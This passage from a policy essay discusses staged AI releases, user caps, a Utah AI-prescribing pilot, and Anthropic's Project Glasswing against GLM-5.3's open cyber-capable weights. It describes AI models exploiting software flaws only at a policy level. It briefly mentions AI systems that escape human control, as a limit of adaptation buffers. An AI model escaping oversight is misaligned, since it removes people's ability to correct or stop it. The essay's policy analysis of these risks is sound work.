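A company that runs its own model could easily obey a cap on users, since it already controls accounts and message limits. Financial regulators have experience with such limits. Guerreiro and colleagues note that more than 50 of them have adopted sandboxes, in which firms try out products on a restricted group of customers.

Guerreiro and colleagues also explain why it may be hard to replace such limits with a tax. Developers may believe their product is safer than the regulator thinks, and the regulator can't observe those beliefs. For example, a developer that is certain its product is harmless expects never to pay a tax on harm, so the tax won't slow it down. Under the best policy in their model, the regulator first either allows a full release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it decides whether the product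 can go on general sale.

The regulator would still have to decide whom to count as a user and how to judge the evidence. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) compares what regulators would need to observe to enforce various rules on AI developers. To enforce a minimum share of computing power for safety research, they would need to know how a company classifies its computing. To enforce a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe, they would need outside assessors' judgment of the risk itself. A fixed cap on users would be relatively easy to enforce, but an adaptive cap would be much harder because the regulator would need harm rates that companies rarely publish and may not know.

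Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set and enforce the cap. Their model has one firm and one regulator, but in practice, if one chatbot were capped, people might switch to another. A national regulator could limit services in its own country, but it would have little control over open-weight models or companies abroad.

The harm from delaying adoption depends on what people would have gained in the meantime. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, early delay does little harm because the two technologies start out equally good. Delay does more harm to a patient who could have had a useful diagnosis today.

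Li Gan estimates the cost, in lost AI services, of slowing AI development, which is a different policy from limiting adoption. The estimates use a scenario of rapid progress based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one policy, a leading company puts all its computing power into safety research before resuming development. This reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario's central estimate, a shorter pause costs only about 4% of the five-year value. These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk.

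Competition from rival countries may limit the delay more than the loss of services does. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country stopped advancing, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. The paper therefore caps the delay at 12 months, far less than the decades in Acemoglu and Lensman's example. A government that wanted to wait longer would need its rivals to slow down too.

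## Releasing in stages and delaying wide access

A company that can't wait years for evidence can still release a product in stages, opening it to a small group first and widening access as evidence comes in. Most people wait a few weeks or months longer, but any fault the company finds in that time has reached only the first group.

### Choosing the group, the time and the rule

Before launching, the company has to decide who gets the product first, how long they will use it before anyone else does, which harms it will count, and at what count it will widen access or stop. The size of the first group matters a great deal. In the earlier example, a feature went to a billion people and caused one case of harm per million user-weeks. The company detected the problem after ten cases and took eight weeks to fix it, by which time there had been about 8,000 cases.

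If the company instead starts with 1% of users, or 10 million people, the ten warning cases appear in about a week. If it keeps access at 1% during the repair, 80 more cases follow, for a total of 90. If it can switch the feature off for this group, the total stays at ten.

| First group | Ten cases after | Cases by the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people | 100 weeks | 11 |
| 1 million | 10 weeks | 18 |
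| 10 million | 1 week | 90 |
| 100 million | 17 hours | 810 |
| 1 billion | 1.7 hours | 8,010 |

Starting with a smaller group is safer but slower. With 1 million people there would be only 18 cases, but the company would need ten weeks to notice the fault. If the feature turned out to be harmless, nearly a billion people would have waited ten weeks for no benefit.

The company doesn't know the harm rate beforehand, so it can't pick the best row. It can instead widen access in steps and use the rule of three to help decide how long each step should last. If N people use the feature for T weeks without a case, the harm rate could still be as high as 3/(NT) per person per week. A group ten times as large could then have up to 30/T cases a week, whatever N is. A tenfold expansion could therefore lead to up to 30 cases a week if it follows one week without a case, or seven or eight if it follows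 four. Going from 1% of users to everyone after one week without a case could lead to up to 300 a week.

The threshold for stopping a release needs to be lower than the average number of cases the fault would cause. A group of 10 million has ten cases a week on average, but by chance has fewer than ten in almost half of all weeks. A company that stops only at ten would often miss the fault in the first week, while one that stops at five would catch it 97% of the time. A lower threshold also causes more false alarms. If the group averaged three such illnesses a week without the feature, a threshold of five would stop a harmless feature about 18% of the time.

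Choosing the first group at random helps because the company can compare how often the same illness occurs in that group and among users who don't have the feature yet. This comparison is especially useful for common problems such as depression, but it is no longer possible once everyone has the feature.

### Where stages fail

A staged release loses much of its value if few people report problems. If people report one case in 100, a first group of 10 million would have about 40 cases in four weeks, but the company would probably receive no reports and would widen access with misplaced confidence. The company would do much better if it looked for cases itself, for example by searching the first group's conversations.

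Slow harms require a longer delay before wide release. The feature described earlier harms one user in 10,000, but only after 26 weeks of use. A first group of 10 million users has 1,000 cases in week 26, and the fix arrives eight weeks later, in week 34. If everyone else got the feature in week 4, they reach 26 weeks of use before the fix, and total cases rise to 100,000. If they got it in week 9, they have used it for only 25 weeks when the fix arrives, and the total stays at 1,000. The first group's head start has to be longer than the repair takes, but it needn't be as long as the harm takes to appear. Real harms don't all appear in the same week, so a company would want a margin much wider than the one week in this example.

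A random 1% of a billion users would include about 7,000 people with signs of an acute mental health crisis, if ChatGPT's rate of 0.07% applied. But companies often start with a convenient group instead of a random one. OpenAI offered its Dots agents first to people on its more expensive plans. Those users probably include few teenagers, so a first month without reported problems would be only weak evidence that the agents have no faults that mainly affect teenagers.

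A company may also widen access because a date it set in advance has arrived. When the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) announced its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model in the meantime while Z.ai tested and strengthened its controls. Z.ai then published the weights under an open licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks of testing is better than none, but a company that announces the end date at the start has partly committed itself to widening access before it has seen the evidence, and it can't withdraw open weights after publishing them.

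Competition adds to the pressure to release widely. In June 2026, while Anthropic was limiting its strongest hacking models to selected organisations, OpenAI made its own cyber model more capable and more permissive. It outperformed Anthropic's models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). When competitors do this, a company that limits access may lose business without reducing total exposure much.

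### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Since 5 October 2026, Utah has let an AI system from Nolla Health write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

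By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without a serious error would rule out only error rates above about 3%. After 500 such prescriptions, the limit would be 0.6%. If the physician found one serious error among the 500, the limit would rise to nearly 1%.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of seeing one in 100 patients | Chance in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 87% | over 99% |
| 1 in 200 | 39% | 92% |
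| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The pilot can therefore reveal whether a system is clearly bad at prescribing, but it probably wouldn't reveal an error that happens once in 1,000 prescriptions. That may be good enough for acne creams, since a mistake will rarely do lasting damage, but the same numbers would be poor evidence that the system can safely prescribe a drug that can kill.

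The later stage adds more evidence if the weekly sample is larger. If a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week, a further year without a serious error would lower the limit to about 1 in 500, but an update to the AI model would restart the count. The physician could also find only problems that are visible in the record, so they would catch an unsuitable drug but might miss a skin reaction three weeks later.

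Two features of the design are worth copying. Oversight loosens after a set number of patients instead of on a set date, so a sudden rush of customers can't move the company to the next stage before anyone has checked its work. During the first stage, a physician can also correct an error before the patient gets the prescription.

### Time to prepare

Staged release mainly protects a product's own users and does less for the victims of misuse, who need time to strengthen their defences before attackers get the tool. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer. It starts when a capability first appears in a leading model and lasts until that capability is widely available. During this period, people know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do.

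Toner was arguing against plans to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands indefinitely. The best model keeps getting more expensive to train, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. She compared this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could guard the big enrichment plants at first, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

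A formula gives the length of such a buffer. If a capability costs C to train today and the cost falls by a factor of f each year, a group with a budget of b can afford it after ln(C/b)/ln(f) years. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and a company's claim two years later to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. At that pace, a group with $1 million would be able to afford a $100 million capability after four years. The buffer ends much sooner if someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because others can then download it instead of training their own.

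According to Toner, developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting a dangerous capability earlier, so that preparation begins sooner. The buffer could still be too short, for example if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also does not expect the approach to work against AI systems that escape human control.

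Bernardi and colleagues describe how to use the time gained by delaying wide access. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write personalised fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The company can protect itself in three ways without controlling who has the model. It can make the attempt harder by keeping staff names and contact details private (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise the emails and limit who can open sensitive files (defence). It can also reduce the damage from a successful attack, for instance by planting false documents among the real ones in advance (remedy).

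AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses road deaths as a precedent. Seat belts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving helped bring deaths down from around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing. The example is encouraging about what adaptation can achieve, but much less so about how quickly it happens, since cars had been common for decades by then.

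### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to create an adaptation buffer. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help, and said it would not make the model generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave early access to large American firms such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase, to the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. They could use the model to defend their own software and open-source software. In June, Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

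By 22 May the early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Fixing them was slower, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) shows with figures from its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
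| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some that Anthropic reported without checking them first, at the maintainers' request. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it suspicious that almost nothing had been patched, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. Part of Anthropic's explanation was that maintainers normally get 90 days, most of which had not yet passed.

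Later evidence is more favourable, at least for the large firms. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 Glasswing firms with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. The Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

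The share of flaws that were exploited fell because the total grew, while the number exploited stayed the same. Mosk's data show that disclosing so many extra flaws gave attackers little new to use, which had been a real worry. But the data don't show that attacks on these firms became rarer, and they can't show whether customers installed the patches.

Installing a fix matters because publishing it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the update reached users, using about $1,000 of computing.

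### How long the head start lasted

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August, about 20 weeks after Glasswing began. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, but by its own account the first open one appeared in less than three.

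Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and other testers rated GLM-5.3 somewhat lower. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, in January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex simulated attacks at least once. That was the firm's best recorded result for an openly available model, but still behind the leading models. Twenty weeks is therefore a low estimate. If open models kept trailing by six or seven months, one fully equal to Mythos Preview would have been due in October or November.

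Even seven months is short compared with how long repairs take. A flaw that a defender found after 30 May still had some of its 90 days left when GLM-5.3's weights came out. That includes every flaw found by the 150 organisations that joined in June.

It is harder to say what the head start prevented. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, because little had changed since GLM-5.3's release. A wave of critical flaws and reported hacks followed that claim, which some people called "Black October". At the end of that month, Lambert still largely held to his claim, though nervously. But his comparison can't show what would have happened in April, because defenders had spent 20 weeks finding and patching flaws by the time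 GLM-5.3 arrived.

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3, but the rise can't be due entirely to open models, since some attackers used resold access.

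The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. So most of the attackers probably got in because organisations hadn't installed updates or secured their accounts, not through the undiscovered flaws that Glasswing was set up to find. Glasswing could therefore have succeeded completely without making many of these victims safer.

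### Who gets the time

The main objection to restricted access is that one company decides who may defend themselves with the best tool. Z.ai made this argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that open-source developers and small security teams need advanced tools too, the reporters Baptista and Chen wrote. Chinese and Russian firms could never join Glasswing, so their customers got less protection, wherever those customers live. Restriction also makes an AI developer's claims harder to check. Glasswing's partners were at first bound to confidentiality, but Anthropic later let them share what they found, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

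Firms outside the programme benefited indirectly. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, found it harder to compete with the model and switched to those firms' software. Mosk found that a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other firms' software.

Hospitals, water utilities and ports may get little from this because many lack the staff to act on a report. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) support restricted access as a way to buy time, but they argue in *Beyond Glasswing* that access alone would not help such organisations much either. They want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that fit a hospital's or a utility's own systems, and send engineers to install them. A US health research agency is already spending more than $40 million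 on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment and networks. Such work takes time, and the power, water and healthcare organisations that joined Glasswing in June had less than three months before GLM-5.3's weights were public.

The buffer is also getting shorter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models released in 2025 trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months on hacking tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of 4 to 7 months for two models from spring 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's CAISI, likewise matched a June model to a closed one from February. Running costs are falling too. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although the cheaper model didn't get as far. AISI's test networks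 had no active defenders, so these figures are better evidence of the gap between models than of the danger to a well-run company.

A four-month gap, with 90 days allowed for each patch, would leave defenders about one month to find the flaws and get users to install the fixes, which few could manage. Preparing before the capability appears, Toner's other way of lengthening the buffer, therefore looks more promising than longer restrictions. Much of this preparation doesn't require access to a frontier model, because the measures that the British agency says would have stopped nearly all the autumn's attacks were already standard advice.
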